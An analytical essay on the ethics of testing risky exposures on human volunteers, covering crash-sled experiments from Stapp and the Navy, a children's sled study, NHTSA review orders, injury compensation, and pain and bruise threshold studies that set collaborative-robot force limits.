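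The argument for investigators going first is persuasive as far as the consent form is concerned. But an investigator's courage doesn't reduce the risk to the next volunteer, and it may reflect misplaced confidence in the apparatus. Self-experiments can also bias a safety test. In a pain-onset study, an engineer who hopes for a high limit may report pain a little late. A developer can reasonably go first to check that the rig works properly, but other people should supply the data.

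### Leaving after the harm has begun

The right to withdraw works best when harm builds gradually and the volunteer can feel it coming. Someone under a slowly increasing load can stop the trial at once. A volunteer on an impact sled can refuse to start but can't stop an impact that lasts a fraction of a second, and the neck pain may not come until the next day. Someone who grades abusive text may feel fine for weeks before starting to sleep badly.

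The same problem is worse in infection trials, because a volunteer can refuse further blood tests but can't undo the infection. Leaving quarantine may put other people at risk, so researchers need to explain any restrictions on leaving before they infect anyone. Some trials also depend on a rescue treatment, which researchers can't give to a volunteer who has gone home and lost touch.

When harm may take time to appear, volunteers need protection that starts before any symptoms and continues after they leave the study. Researchers can space out exposures so that symptoms from the first have time to appear before the second, and can cap the total dose, even for volunteers who want to continue. They should also keep offering medical or psychological care to people who leave, because volunteers who would lose treatment by quitting have a strong reason to stay.

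### Who pays for an injury

If volunteers take risks for other people's benefit, it seems unfair that they should also bear the expense of any injury. The National Research Council says an ethical dosing study must provide compensation and medical care for research injuries. The Common Rule does not require either, so an injured American may have to rely on a promise in the consent form, personal health insurance, or a lawsuit. A lawsuit normally requires proof that somebody was at fault, and people may be injured in a careful study without anyone being at fault. An employee hurt in a company's test can usually claim workers' compensation without showing fault, but an independent contractor usually can't, and many states restrict claims for purely psychological injury.

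Germany's Medicines Act generally requires the sponsor of a drug trial to take out insurance that pays for death or injury even when nobody else is liable, with cover of at least €500,000 for each death or permanent loss of the ability to work. The volunteer doesn't have to show that the researchers were careless, although the two sides can still dispute whether the trial caused the injury. The sponsor also pays for some of the risk in advance through the premium.

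The German duty depends on what the researchers are testing, so the Medicines Act does not apply to a study of robot contact or abusive chatbot output. Volunteers in such a study have no-fault cover only if another law, an ethics committee or the sponsor provides it. Physical injuries on a test rig are fairly easy to insure because they usually show up soon and leave medical evidence. An annotator who becomes depressed eight months into a contract would find it much harder to prove the cause, even under a no-fault policy.

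## How is human tolerance of car crashes tested on living volunteers?

Most ethics committees today would probably refuse the experiments that founded crash research. John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, wanted to know how violent a stop a pilot could survive. According to the Linda Hall Library, the conventional wisdom at the time was that more than 18 g, or 18 times the acceleration due to gravity, would be fatal. Stapp strapped himself to a rocket sled that stopped almost immediately at the end of its run. He made sixteen runs between December 1947 and August 1948, at up to 35 g, according to the New Mexico Museum of Space History's *John P. Stapp*.

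Stapp suffered several concussions, cracked ribs and retinal bleeding on the sleds, and he broke the same wrist twice, according to White Eagle Aerospace, a company that writes about aviation history. When he passed 38 g, his superiors told him to stop. He made one last run, on December 10, 1954. Others had volunteered, but he rode himself because he didn't want to put anyone else in that much danger. The sled reached 632 miles per hour in five seconds. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *December 10, 1954* gives the deceleration as 40 g, while Reichhardt (2010), in *The Human Crash Test Dummy*, gives 46.2 g. The figures may differ because one is a brief peak.

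Lawrence Patrick, an engineer at Wayne State University in Detroit, applied the same approach to cars. By the usual account, he rode a deceleration sled some 400 times, and he and his students let a heavy pendulum hit them in the chest. The students' participation is the harder case ethically, because the professor running the tests also had authority over their degrees. Patrick also co-authored *Dynamic Response of the Head and Neck of the Living Human* (Ewing, Thomas and colleagues, 1969), which presented the design and first data of a joint Army and Navy program on frontal impacts.

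### The Navy's volunteers

In 1971 the US Navy opened a laboratory in New Orleans that ran such tests for more than two decades. It recruited junior enlisted sailors as subjects from a basic-training center in Orlando, Florida. According to a brochure from the Naval Biodynamics Laboratory, the volunteers had to meet strict mental and physical standards, and they worked in the laboratory's departments when they weren't riding the sled. This arrangement was convenient, but people just out of basic training have little experience of refusing Navy requests.

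The main machine used compressed nitrogen to fire a sled along a 700-foot track. *Guidelines for Safe Human Experimental Exposure to Impact Acceleration* (Weiss and Lustick, 1986) describes how the staff chose the loads. Each man first nodded, tilted and turned his head as fast as he could, to show how much acceleration his own muscles could produce. Most protocols then began at 3 g, within that voluntary range, and the staff raised the load by 1 g at a time. They could raise it by 2 g when repeating an experiment that had already proved mild. They monitored each man's heart and head movement throughout, and could stop below the planned maximum.

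The guidelines recommended limits to the laboratory's ethics committee. For a frontal impact, the limit was 15.6 g for a tenth of a second, during which the sled went from rest to about 65 kilometers per hour. The limit for a sideways impact of similar length was only 7.2 g, because the head and neck were free to whip toward the shoulder. For an impact from behind, the limit was 6 g. The staff could exceed these limits only with substantial justification from injury models, and only by 1 g at a time.

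Weiss and Lustick ruled out any load likely to cause broken bones, slipped discs, torn ligaments or lasting impairment. They accepted sore muscles, bruises from the straps, short headaches and even "mild concussion similar to that observed in sports activities", provided it left no residual effects. Doctors have since become much more worried about repeated mild concussions in sport, and a committee today would be unlikely to treat a mild concussion as comparable to a bruise.

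Several men fainted before or after an impact, from the straps and the stress. The tight restraint stopped one man's heart for eight or nine seconds just before the sled was due to fire, which a limit on g could not have prevented. Headache was the most common complaint after an impact, and could be severe for up to a minute. One man's neck stayed sore for two weeks. Another stretched a bundle of nerves near the shoulder and had pain down his arm, and a third developed irregular heartbeats of a kind that can precede a dangerous rhythm. All three recovered, though the laboratory dropped the men with the sore neck and the irregular heartbeats from the program. Weiss and Lustick state that the recommended loads had injured nobody, but they don't give the load at which each of these men was hurt.

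The guidelines report that in frontal runs at about 15 g, the men's heads reached an average peak angular acceleration of 1,800 radians per second squared, a measure of how sharply the head starts to rotate. Other researchers had caused concussions in monkeys, scaled the results up to the human brain, and projected that this level would concuss half the people exposed to it. Thirteen men rode the sharpest of these runs. If the projection was right, the chance that all thirteen would escape concussion was about 1 in 8,000, yet the medical summary mentions headaches and no concussions. The projection was probably too pessimistic, unless the staff recorded some mild concussions as headaches. Weiss and Lustick planned to go no higher until their own monkey experiments showed that it was safe. They also cited Stapp's last ride as a sign that their limit was extremely conservative, but one man's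 ride is weak evidence for that.

The laboratory gave volunteers the same medical examination when they joined, when they left and three years later. The man with the sore neck showed no lasting effects at follow-up. Three years is a short follow-up, because a damaged disc in a young man's neck may not cause symptoms until middle age.

An Air Force series suggests that the Navy's limits did not leave a wide safety margin in every direction. Patra, Kaleps and Perry (1996), in *Analysis of an injury of the head/neck complex*, examined an injury in connection with 82 volunteer tests at 10 g on a vertical tower, where the load runs up the spine. The Navy's limit in that direction was 12.5 g. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since the Air Force volunteers sat almost upright, while the Navy's lay on their backs with their heads on a headrest.

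### What Order 700-1 required

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, also pays outside laboratories for crash research. In Order 700-1, NHTSA (1980) laid down how its staff and contractors had to treat volunteers, in the United States or abroad. After an amendment in 1981, a project went through these steps:

1. The agency's manager for the contract, or its own researcher if the work was in-house, declared that the project would use human subjects.
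2. The Human Use Review Panel, which advised the agency on such projects, decided whether they would be "subjects at risk". An Associate Administrator, a senior official, had to approve that finding.
3. The manager or researcher wrote a risk/benefit analysis. For contract work, the manager also required bidders to describe their safeguards and enclose a consent form.
4. The panel reviewed the project and recommended approval, changes or rejection.
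5. The Associate Administrator decided. If the answer was yes, the agency's chief lawyer had to approve the project too.
6. An IRB approved the work before it began.

The order defined a "subject at risk" as anyone who might suffer physical, psychological or social injury because the research added to "the ordinary risks of daily life". It counted the recognized risks of a person's chosen occupation among those ordinary risks. A professional test driver could therefore face a good deal of danger in a study without being "at risk", even though an office worker in the same test would be.

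The person writing the risk/benefit analysis had to weigh the risk to volunteers, the expected benefits and, unusually, "the harm to society which might result" from not doing the research. This is close to the harm that Eyal accuses ethics committees of overlooking when they delay a trial. It is reasonable to count, but in crash research it can outweigh everything else. More than 50,000 people died on American roads in 1980, and the risk to twenty volunteers will always look small next to that number. The fair comparison is with the deaths that the study has a realistic chance of preventing, but the order did not specify this. It also left the first draft of the analysis to the person responsible for the program, who had an obvious interest in the result.

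The order came with a checklist, much of it about engineering and medicine. It covered whether someone had certified the equipment as safe for people to ride; whether the tests would use a "stepped-severity" system, in which each subject's exposure rises gradually; and whether another method could supply the data. It also covered medical examinations before and after the test, monitoring during it, trained emergency staff and practice drills. The contractor needed a way to tell whether volunteers understood the risk, beyond getting a signature. A standard contract clause obliged the contractor to provide the facilities and professional attention that an injured subject required, which goes beyond the Common Rule. The order was weaker on compensation, requiring the contractor only to explain its provisions, "if any".

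The person running a project, either the contract manager or an in-house researcher, had to stop it and notify the panel if results showed that further research was unnecessary, inappropriate or riskier than expected. The "unnecessary" condition protected volunteers from more impacts once the question had an answer. But the manager would also have had the most to lose from stopping. The order gave the panel no power to halt a project. The panel monitored a project only when the Associate Administrator asked, and it passed reports of injuries upward. The contractor did have to report any unexpected injury to its IRB and the contract manager before continuing, and each volunteer could leave at any time.

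### The rules today

In November 2006, NHTSA replaced Order 700-1 with Order 700-5, which dropped the Human Use Review Panel and the agency's own risk/benefit analysis. NHTSA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2020) reproduces Order 700-5 as the policy in force. An IRB with a federal assurance, a formal commitment to follow the research rules, must approve the study and keep it under review. The contractor certifies the approval to NHTSA, and a senior official notifies the head of the agency in writing of the proposed research. The order covers research that NHTSA performs, funds or regulates, and applies the same IRB requirement to tests on donated bodies.

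Since November 2022, a standard clause for Department of Transportation contracts, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, has required contractors to follow the department's version of the Common Rule and any additional policy of the agency concerned. Contractors must also maintain a committee competent to review research on human subjects. NHTSA probably does not impose these requirements on a carmaker that pays for its own sled tests.

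The newer system is more independent because officials who want the data no longer make the decision. However, it lacks some useful guidance from the old checklist. Order 700-5 has a detailed appendix on sparing animals pain, but nothing comparable for people on raising test severity in steps, certifying equipment or holding emergency drills. An IRB with enough engineering expertise will raise these points anyway.

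Many of NHTSA's own volunteers now face a different kind of risk. At its test center in East Liberty, Ohio, members of the public drive instrumented cars or sit in a simulator while researchers study how they use driver-assistance systems. A commercial IRB and the agency's lawyers approve the consent forms. If a study collects information from ten or more people, the Paperwork Reduction Act also requires NHTSA to publish the procedures for public comment and get clearance from the White House budget office. Although the law is meant to reduce paperwork, the comment period lets outsiders object before the study begins.

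### Boys on a crash sled

Child dummies help engineers design restraints for children. Designers had based the child dummy's spine on a scaled-down adult dummy spine. Arbogast, Balasubramanian and colleagues suspected that this sent the dummy's head along the wrong path (*Comparison of kinematic responses of the head and spine*). To check, they needed to see how real children move in a crash.

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) had begun working on a suitable sled in 2006 with two universities and Takata, then a major maker of seat belts and airbags. CHOP's *Pediatric Volunteer Kinematics* describes this work as the first effort to test children in this way. The main frontal study used 20 boys aged 6 to 14 and 10 men, who sat belted on the sled while cameras tracked markers on their bodies.

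The researchers based their safety limit on an amusement-park bumper-car collision, which they measured as having a peak acceleration of 4.9 g, a rise time of 55.7 milliseconds and a total duration of 110 milliseconds. They then built a compressed-air sled to reproduce the collision and ran it more gently than the ride. In an early series with five boys aged 9 to 12 and five men, the average peak was 3.59 g for the boys and 3.78 g for the men, about a quarter below the bumper car's.

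Two IRBs approved the main study. The parents gave permission and the boys assented, which under US rules means that they actively agreed rather than merely failed to object.

For children, the classification of risk can decide whether a study is allowed. Under the extra federal rules for research on children, a healthy child who gains nothing from a study can normally take part only if the risk is minimal. Local boards can approve slightly more risk if the research promises vital knowledge about a disorder or condition the child has, but being a car passenger is hard to count as one. Otherwise, the study needs review by an expert panel and approval from the US Secretary of Health and Human Services. Takata paid for the main studies, so these rules may have applied only because the institutions chose to follow them. Either way, the case for testing healthy boys depended heavily on the comparison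 with a bumper car.

### Is a fairground ride a sound measure of minimal risk?

The bumper-car benchmark has several strengths. The researchers measured the ride, whereas many committees rely on intuition. Parents signing a consent form can understand the comparison because they know what a bumper car is, and so can a boy of seven. The sled's impact also stayed below the level of the ride's, and a child on bumper cars takes many knocks in a few minutes.

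The ride is less clearly part of "daily life", since few children go on bumper cars more than a few times a year. Taken literally, this objection is fairly weak, because children also jump off walls and fall over at football, and some of those jolts are probably sharper than anything on the sled, though much shorter.

A better objection is that two impacts with the same peak can load the body differently. Weiss and Lustick list seven factors that determine an impact's severity: its direction, its peak, how fast the load rises, its duration, how fast the load falls, the person's posture and restraint, and the tension in the straps beforehand. The bumper-car measurements cover the peak, the rise and the duration. A child in a bumper car sees the collision coming and can brace against the steering wheel, whereas a belt holds the volunteer's chest while the head keeps moving. Lowering the peak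 by a quarter leaves some margin for such differences, but the acceleration figures alone don't show whether that margin is enough.

The benchmark also lacks an injury rate. The researchers believed that the ride was harmless to riders, and they were very likely right about serious injuries, but a child who has a stiff neck the next morning doesn't usually report it to the fairground. Without injury records from ride operators and a follow-up survey of riders, a committee can compare only loads, not risks, and has to assume that the accepted load is safe. That assumption is reasonable for a 3.6 g impact on screened, healthy boys, but it would be a poor precedent for a researcher who wanted to test at 8 g because some roller coaster reaches it.

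### What zero injuries can prove

Arbogast and colleagues call their tests "non-injurious". Suppose that none of the 20 boys was hurt. If each boy had the same chance *p* of injury, the chance that all 20 would escape is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Although none of the boys was injured, their results alone therefore can't rule out a true injury risk of nearly 14 percent, or about one boy in seven. This doesn't mean the risk is likely to be that high. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

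| People tested, none injured | Injury risk not excluded |
|---|---|
| 16 (Navy, 13 g diagonal impact, in Weiss and Lustick) | 17% |
| 17 (Navy, 15.6 g frontal impact, in Weiss and Lustick) | 16% |
| 20 (the boys) | 14% |
| 30 (the boys and the men) | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% |

Repeating the test on the same boys provides less evidence of safety than the formula implies, because a boy with an unusually strong neck will pass every time. No ethics committee would let researchers put 30,000 children on a sled to show that it is safe.

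Evidence that the sled is safe therefore has to come from sources other than the boys. Some comes from fairgrounds, where large numbers of children ride bumper cars and serious injuries would be hard to miss. The sled's limited acceleration is further evidence, since CHOP gives its maximum as 4 g. The Navy's results help least. Its volunteers took about four times the load, but they were fit adults in a full harness, and the children's study was done because researchers doubted that a child's spine behaves like a small adult's.

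### From the sled to a severe crash

The bumper-car pulse corresponds to a speed change of roughly 10 to 12 kilometers per hour, depending on the pulse's shape. In the US government's frontal crash rating, a car hits a barrier at 56 kilometers per hour. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the car and its restraints must absorb more than 20 times as much energy per kilogram of passenger.

A severe crash differs from a low-speed volunteer test in more than scale. At low speed, a volunteer's muscles can hold the head back, so the sensors partly record the volunteer's own effort. In a severe crash, the forces overwhelm the muscles, and the outcome depends on when bones and ligaments fail. Volunteer tests can't show where that point is, because a properly run test stops well short of it. Weiss and Lustick report that, when the head bends forward, the highest recommended shear force at the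 base of the skull from tests on living people was 787 newtons. Donated bodies had taken 1,944 newtons without damage to bone or ligament, although muscle strain can't be detected in a dead body. The volunteers' figure is a load that people can bear, and the point of injury may be more than twice as high. In nonhuman primates with electrodes in the brain and spinal cord, nerve signals changed substantially at sled loads of 80 to 100 g, far beyond anything the Navy's volunteers experienced.

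Low-speed results are still useful for checking whether a dummy or computer model moves like a person in mild impacts. A model that fails this check deserves little trust at higher speeds, and even one that passes may be inaccurate there. The Navy's volunteers were all men and the main children's study used only boys, so the check is missing for women and girls.

Researchers continue to use volunteers partly because their models have underestimated injuries in real people. Among astronauts from the United States and its partners who landed in Russian Soyuz capsules, 34 percent were hurt, mostly with bruises and scrapes. About 6 percent had moderate injuries, while the models had predicted 1 percent or less. NASA and the Air Force responded by running impact tests on volunteers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio.

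That work has continued into the 2020s. In November 2023, the laboratory there was preparing volunteers to test a seat and space suit for the Orion spacecraft on its vertical deceleration tower. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, sought 10 to 12 men and women on active duty for further impacts on the tower in August and September 2026. Defense Department policy bars superiors from influencing service members' decisions to take part, a protection that would have mattered to the Navy's recruits in Orlando. The data may help to establish injury risk curves, which give the probability of injury at each load, for future lunar landers. But even if all 12 volunteers are unhurt, the risk of injury at the tested load could still be as high as 22 percent, so most of the curve will have to come from other evidence.

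## How can researchers let robots strike people?

Unlike a rider on a crash sled, a volunteer in the gentlest kind of robot-contact test holds a switch that ends the contact at once. Using the switch also gives the researchers their measurement. In the main studies, a plunger or a swinging weight touches the volunteer instead of a robot, because its force is easier to control than that of a moving arm.

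KAN (2014), a German commission on workplace safety and standards, accepts that even the best control technology can't prevent every collision between workers and collaborative robots. Engineers therefore limit the force and pressure of some robots whenever they might touch someone, a method known as power and force limiting. To choose the limits, they need to know how much force and pressure people can tolerate. *Study on meaningful and verified thresholds for minimizing the consequences* (2014), from the German research organization Fraunhofer, concludes that only collision tests on living people can verify such limits. Tests with pig skin and instrumented devices can measure the load from a collision, but not the pain it would cause.

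### Clamping and impact

Clamping happens when a robot traps part of the body against something fixed, for example by pressing a hand onto a table. The force builds up slowly and lasts until the robot stops or backs away. In an impact, the robot hits a part of the body that is free to move, and the contact lasts a fraction of a second. A fast blow to a trapped body part combines the two. According to *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019), ISO/TS 15066, the international specification for collaborative robots, does not allow such a blow because the risk of injury is too high.

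People can stand a larger force if it is brief. In Behrens and Pliske (2019), *Human-Robot Collaboration*, the recommended force limits for a blunt impact are 1.1 to 2.8 times those for clamping, depending on the part of the body.

The shape of the robot matters too, so each body part has both a pressure limit and a force limit. The permitted force is the smaller of the force limit and the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area. For clamping the back of the non-dominant hand, Behrens and Pliske recommend limits of 180 newtons per square centimeter and 140 newtons. A narrow edge pressing evenly on half a square centimeter is therefore limited to 90 newtons. For a flat pad covering two square centimeters, the pressure limit would allow 360 newtons, so the force limit of 140 applies. The scheme doesn't extend to a robot holding a screwdriver. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) point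 out in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* that limits based on pain from blunt impacts are difficult to use for edged or pointed parts.

### A test from start to finish

Behrens and Pliske describe in detail three studies that Fraunhofer IFF, a factory automation institute in Magdeburg, ran with doctors from the local university between 2015 and 2019. The studies involved 112 volunteers in five groups. The university's ethics committee approved the work in April 2015 (reference 37/15), a continuation in 2017, and the last study in 2019 (reference 13/19).

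Before the first test, the doctors wrote a report on the risk at each of the 29 body sites for which ISO/TS 15066 sets limits. They had the arms and legs tested first. The team moved on to the more delicate sites only when those tests had shown that painful forces were far below the forces that cause severe injury. The doctors ruled out testing the neck muscle because vital nerves run close to it, and a volunteer who briefly lost consciousness could fall badly. The team estimated the neck muscle's limit from the jaw muscle.

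The institute advertised in local newspapers and on bulletin boards. A scientist and a doctor explained the study at a meeting, and people then had a week to sign up. The researchers drew names at random from the men and women who signed up. Doctors examined those selected and withheld clearance for particular body sites in six of them. Volunteers signed a consent form before their first session and could refuse without giving a reason.

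At each session, the test supervisor asked how the volunteer felt, postponed the session if the answer was "not well", and marked the sites on the skin. Straps and vacuum cushions held the body part still. The volunteer wore a sleep mask and headphones playing nature sounds to avoid tensing up just before contact.

To test clamping, the supervisor turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer's skin. The rod advanced only while the volunteer held a three-position switch in the middle. At the first slight pain, the volunteer pushed the switch to its last position and the rod sprang back. Letting go also cut the force, which is sensible because a startled person may clench or open their hand.

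For impacts, the supervisor released a pendulum from a low height, caught it after it bounced off the volunteer, and released it again from slightly higher. The supervisor repeated this until the volunteer said "stop". Afterward, the supervisor looked for swelling or bleeding under the skin and asked whether the volunteer was ready for the next site. The German insurer HDI covered the volunteers against injury and never had to pay a claim.

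The switch gives consent an unusual form. Volunteers sign for the study as a whole, but they also agree again, in effect, at every turn of the crank. In most risky studies, researchers lose data when someone quits early. In this one, they have no reason to want anyone to hold on, because they are measuring the point at which the volunteer stops, and a person who puts up with pain before signaling gives them a wrong answer.

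Volunteers have less control over the pendulum, because saying "stop" prevents only the next blow, and they wear a mask and headphones, so they can't tell when one is coming. They depend on a supervisor to hear "stop" and act on it. A second person whose only task is to watch the volunteer would be an inexpensive safeguard.

One volunteer left partway through. Behrens and Pliske used a statistical model that can handle missing results, which removes one reason to press people to finish.

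### One bruise in 750, or one person in ten?

The largest study of clamping is project FP 317, which the University of Mainz carried out with a research institute of the DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. They pay when a worker is hurt, so they have a financial interest in limits low enough to prevent injuries. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a motor-driven plunger with a rounded face 14 millimeters square pressed on the volunteer with a force that rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second until the volunteer pushed a button. At that rate, a typical test on the jaw muscle lasted a few seconds.

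DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports tests on 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. The researchers tested them at 29 sites on the body in three rounds. The median pain threshold was 15 newtons at the jaw muscle and 58 newtons at the pad of the non-dominant index finger. At that fingertip, the most sensitive tenth of people felt pain at 35 newtons or less, while the least sensitive tenth felt it only at 102 newtons or more.

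The researchers found 16 bruises, all minimal, in 12,047 measurements. That is about one bruise for every 753 measurements, but the bruises occurred in ten people, a tenth of the volunteers.

The consent form should give the second figure, because volunteers sign up for the whole study, which meant about 120 measurements each, and want to know their chance of going home with a bruise. The smaller figure is accurate, but it gives the risk from a single measurement, and nobody signed up for just one. With only 100 people, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 18 percent, so the form should be no more precise than "roughly one person in ten".

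A good form would also say where and when the bruises appeared. All were on the pelvis, upper leg or calf. If the measurements were spread evenly over the 29 sites, about 1,250 were taken at those three, and the bruising rate there was closer to 1 in 80. The bruises also seem to have clustered in certain people. If they had occurred at random, about 15 volunteers would have had at least one, but only ten did. Someone who bruises easily should therefore expect a higher risk than average.

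The per-measurement figure is still useful to an ethics committee deciding how many repeats to allow. No bruises appeared until the second round. Most of the variation in the results came from differences between people, which repeated rounds do little to reduce. The Mainz researchers had to run the rounds to learn this, but a later study could test each person fewer times and probably lose little. A small bruise is trivial, and people accept one from a blood test, but there is no point in causing bruises to collect data that hardly change the results.

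### Harder blows

Fraunhofer's pendulum weighed up to about 16 kilograms in these tests and moved at no more than 1.25 meters per second. At its heaviest and fastest, it carried about as much energy as a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 1.3 meters. The team collected about 29,000 results from clamping and impact tests and saw no injuries, not even slight skin damage.

This is consistent with the bruises in Mainz. Only 11 of the Magdeburg volunteers had the Mainz type of test, with a small hard plunger, and if one person in ten bruises, the chance that none of the 11 would bruise is nearly one in three. The Magdeburg checks may also have missed injuries, because "no injuries" in the pain studies means no visible ones. In a separate study, described below, Behrens and Elkmann found that magnetic resonance scans detect some injuries that can't be seen by looking at the skin.

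The volunteers took blows to the forehead, temple and jaw muscle, although Behrens and Elkmann noted in 2019 that the specification did not allow robots to hit anyone's head or neck. The median pain threshold for a blunt impact on the forehead was 85 newtons, but individual thresholds ranged from 10 to 485. If pain is the stopping point, the volunteers who feel it least are hit hardest. Pain in the skin is also a poor guide to effects on the brain. For head impacts, a committee should set a fixed maximum based on what is known about concussion, as well as requiring that testing stop when a volunteer says so.

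In an impact trial, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea used a pendulum to strike 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh. They left out the hand and pelvis because of the risk of fractures. The pendulum could reach 3.3 meters per second, but they set a fixed limit of 2 based on earlier tests on minipig skin. They stopped when a volunteer reported pain or when a sensation lasted more than 15 minutes. The hospital's IRB approved the plan only after changes to the exclusion criteria, the recruitment advertising and the insurance.

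Two volunteers' thighs reddened, and the researchers saw no bruises. But they photographed the skin immediately after the collision, and a bruise can take a day or more to show. The test's safety also depends on raising the speed in small steps, yet the paper gives the step between blows as 0.1 meters per second in one place and 0.5 in another. From a starting speed of 0.8, the smaller step raises the energy by about a quarter, while the larger one multiplies it by more than two and a half.

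Researchers at the same university had already gone further with clamping. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, pressed on 40 men in their twenties at all 29 sites, including the neck muscle that the Magdeburg doctors had ruled out. Each volunteer signalled when the pain began, and the researchers kept pressing until he could bear no more or felt that continuing might injure him. They also watched his face, aiming for about 8 out of 10 on a pain scale.

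A volunteer can still end the test at any time, but this protects him less because the researchers now want the signal to come late, and a young man may not want to seem weak in front of them. Both Korean trials excluded the university's own medical and mechanical engineering students. The stated reason in the impact trial was fairness of the results, but the rule also keeps professors from doing what Lawrence Patrick did at Wayne State, which was to test the endurance of students he graded.

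Han and colleagues followed up better than the other teams. They photographed the skin after at least 24 hours, and a specialist pressed each site after one to two days and asked about remaining pain. Most volunteers were still tender at the breastbone and the base of the neck, but only when pressed there. The paper contradicts itself on skin damage. The text reports no reactions of grade 3 or above (grade 3 includes purple bruising), but the caption to its example photographs describes grade 3 reactions. The paper also mentions minor bruising in very few volunteers but gives no count, so a future volunteer can't learn from it how many of the 40 men were bruised.

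### How pain became a limit

The first limits for collaborative robots came from German accident insurers, who searched the literature for injury data. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, adopted these figures along with new pressure limits from Mainz. The Mainz figures covered only clamping with a small, fairly hard object. For impacts, the specification mostly doubled the clamping limits, an estimate that the pendulum studies later set out to check.

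The specification reduces the range of pain thresholds to one number by taking the 75th percentile, the load at which three in four people have already begun to feel pain. A robot that stays within this "pain-onset limit" may therefore still hurt most of the people it touches at the maximum permitted load, though only slightly if the measurements are right.

Behrens and Pliske think some of the measurements are wrong. They tested 11 people with the same device as Mainz and found similar forces at the onset of pain but much lower pressures. The table compares the 75th-percentile peak pressures, in newtons per square centimeter, for clamping with a small hard probe.

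| Body site | Limit in ISO/TS 15066 | Pain onset, Behrens and Pliske | Pain onset, Han and colleagues | Most the volunteer could bear, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 61 | 292 |
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 30 | 23 | 118 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 | 39 | 167 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 190 | 180 | 148 | 668 |
| Thigh | 250 | 80 | 71 | 267 |

The limit is close to the onset of pain on the back of the hand, but close to the most that young Korean men could bear on the jaw, abdomen and thigh.

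The two German teams agreed on force, so the gap most likely comes from how they calculated pressure from a thin sensor film that doesn't cover the whole probe. The Mainz figures for the jaw muscle look odd even by themselves. A median force of 15 newtons, spread over the plunger's two square centimeters, averages about 8 newtons per square centimeter, yet the median peak pressure was 66. Some concentration at the edges is normal, but soft tissue should spread the load more evenly than that. Eleven people are a small control group, though the Korean results support the same conclusion. Behrens and Pliske recommended replacing the Mainz pressures in future standards.

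If a company measures its robot with a more accurate film, the old limits could permit several times the pressure at which pain begins. The volunteers in Mainz accepted bruises to make workers safer, and an error in processing the data could undo part of that benefit. Ethics committees review the plan for a study but don't see how the data are later turned into a rule.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, Part 2 now incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification, including its contact limits. Part 1 divides robots into two classes. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, it also specifies how to measure the maximum force of Class I robots, which are weak and pose little hazard. The test is done on the robot, without volunteers. DGUV says it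 has submitted the Magdeburg results to the standards committees for the next revision.

### Should researchers bruise people on purpose?

Limits based on the first sign of pain make robots slow. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reports the view that such limits would be too low for useful work, and Roland Behrens's team was already looking for an alternative at the time. The alternative is to let a collision cause a slight bruise or swelling, provided that the skin doesn't break. Fraunhofer IFF's *Robots* presents this as something accident insurers, robot makers and their customers agree on. DGUV likewise bases the permitted load on the onset of either pain or injury, depending on the risk of a collision in the workplace.

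To find out where injury begins, researchers have to injure people. *A design metric for safety assessment of industrial robot design* describes the institute's first study, a 2014 pilot in which it struck four people on the left arm. For *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023) then struck 22 volunteers at four places on the hand and arm, a little harder each time, until a bruise or swelling appeared. The robot maker KUKA and the carmaker Daimler supported the work.

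In the injury study, the researchers waited more than seven days between blows so that a bruise had time to show, whereas in the pain study the next blow came within seconds. Volunteers can't feel a bruise before it forms, so the wait protects them in place of the switch used in a clamping test. But it works only if the examination afterward is reliable. If visual checks miss some injuries, as Behrens and Elkmann found, some volunteers may have taken a harder blow on tissue that was already damaged. Researchers who repeat the study should scan the site before each harder blow.

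Under the National Research Council's test for pesticide studies, an experiment whose only purpose is to loosen a limit may not cause even brief pain. The injury study had a better justification than allowing robots to move faster. Standards bodies had assumed that a load too weak to hurt is also too weak to injure, but Behrens and colleagues note that nobody had verified this. If the assumption is false, robots that comply with the rules are bruising workers.

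The results support the assumption only in part. Behrens and Elkmann reported in 2019 that pain thresholds were higher than injury thresholds, which would mean people can be injured before they feel pain. The analysis published in 2023 was more reassuring. It compared existing pain limits with the load at which a quarter of people would be injured, and found that the limits give suitable protection against impact injuries, but not at every site. Getting this useful information meant causing a bruise or swelling at up to four places on each volunteer's hand and arm. That seems acceptable for healthy adults who understand that a bruise is the intended result. It would be much harder to defend for the head or the abdomen, where the first injury may be more serious than a bruise.

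Han and colleagues propose a looser standard, the most pain a person can bear, arguing that robots could then work faster with little added risk. Their data don't support this as a limit for workers, because at the 75th percentile, three in four people would already have reached the most pain they could bear. The volunteers had also agreed to the pain and could end it, unlike a worker trapped by a robot arm.

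### People outside the sample

Every study described here chose healthy adults, which is reasonable because a volunteer with a clotting disorder could be badly hurt. But the screening also excludes the people for whom the limits are least reliable. Han and colleagues excluded anyone with diabetes or abnormal sensation. Diabetes can dull the nerves, so a person with diabetes may feel nothing at a load that damages the skin. Someone taking blood thinners may bruise well before feeling pain. Both may work in a factory. DGUV cautions that the Mainz results can't readily be applied to sick people.

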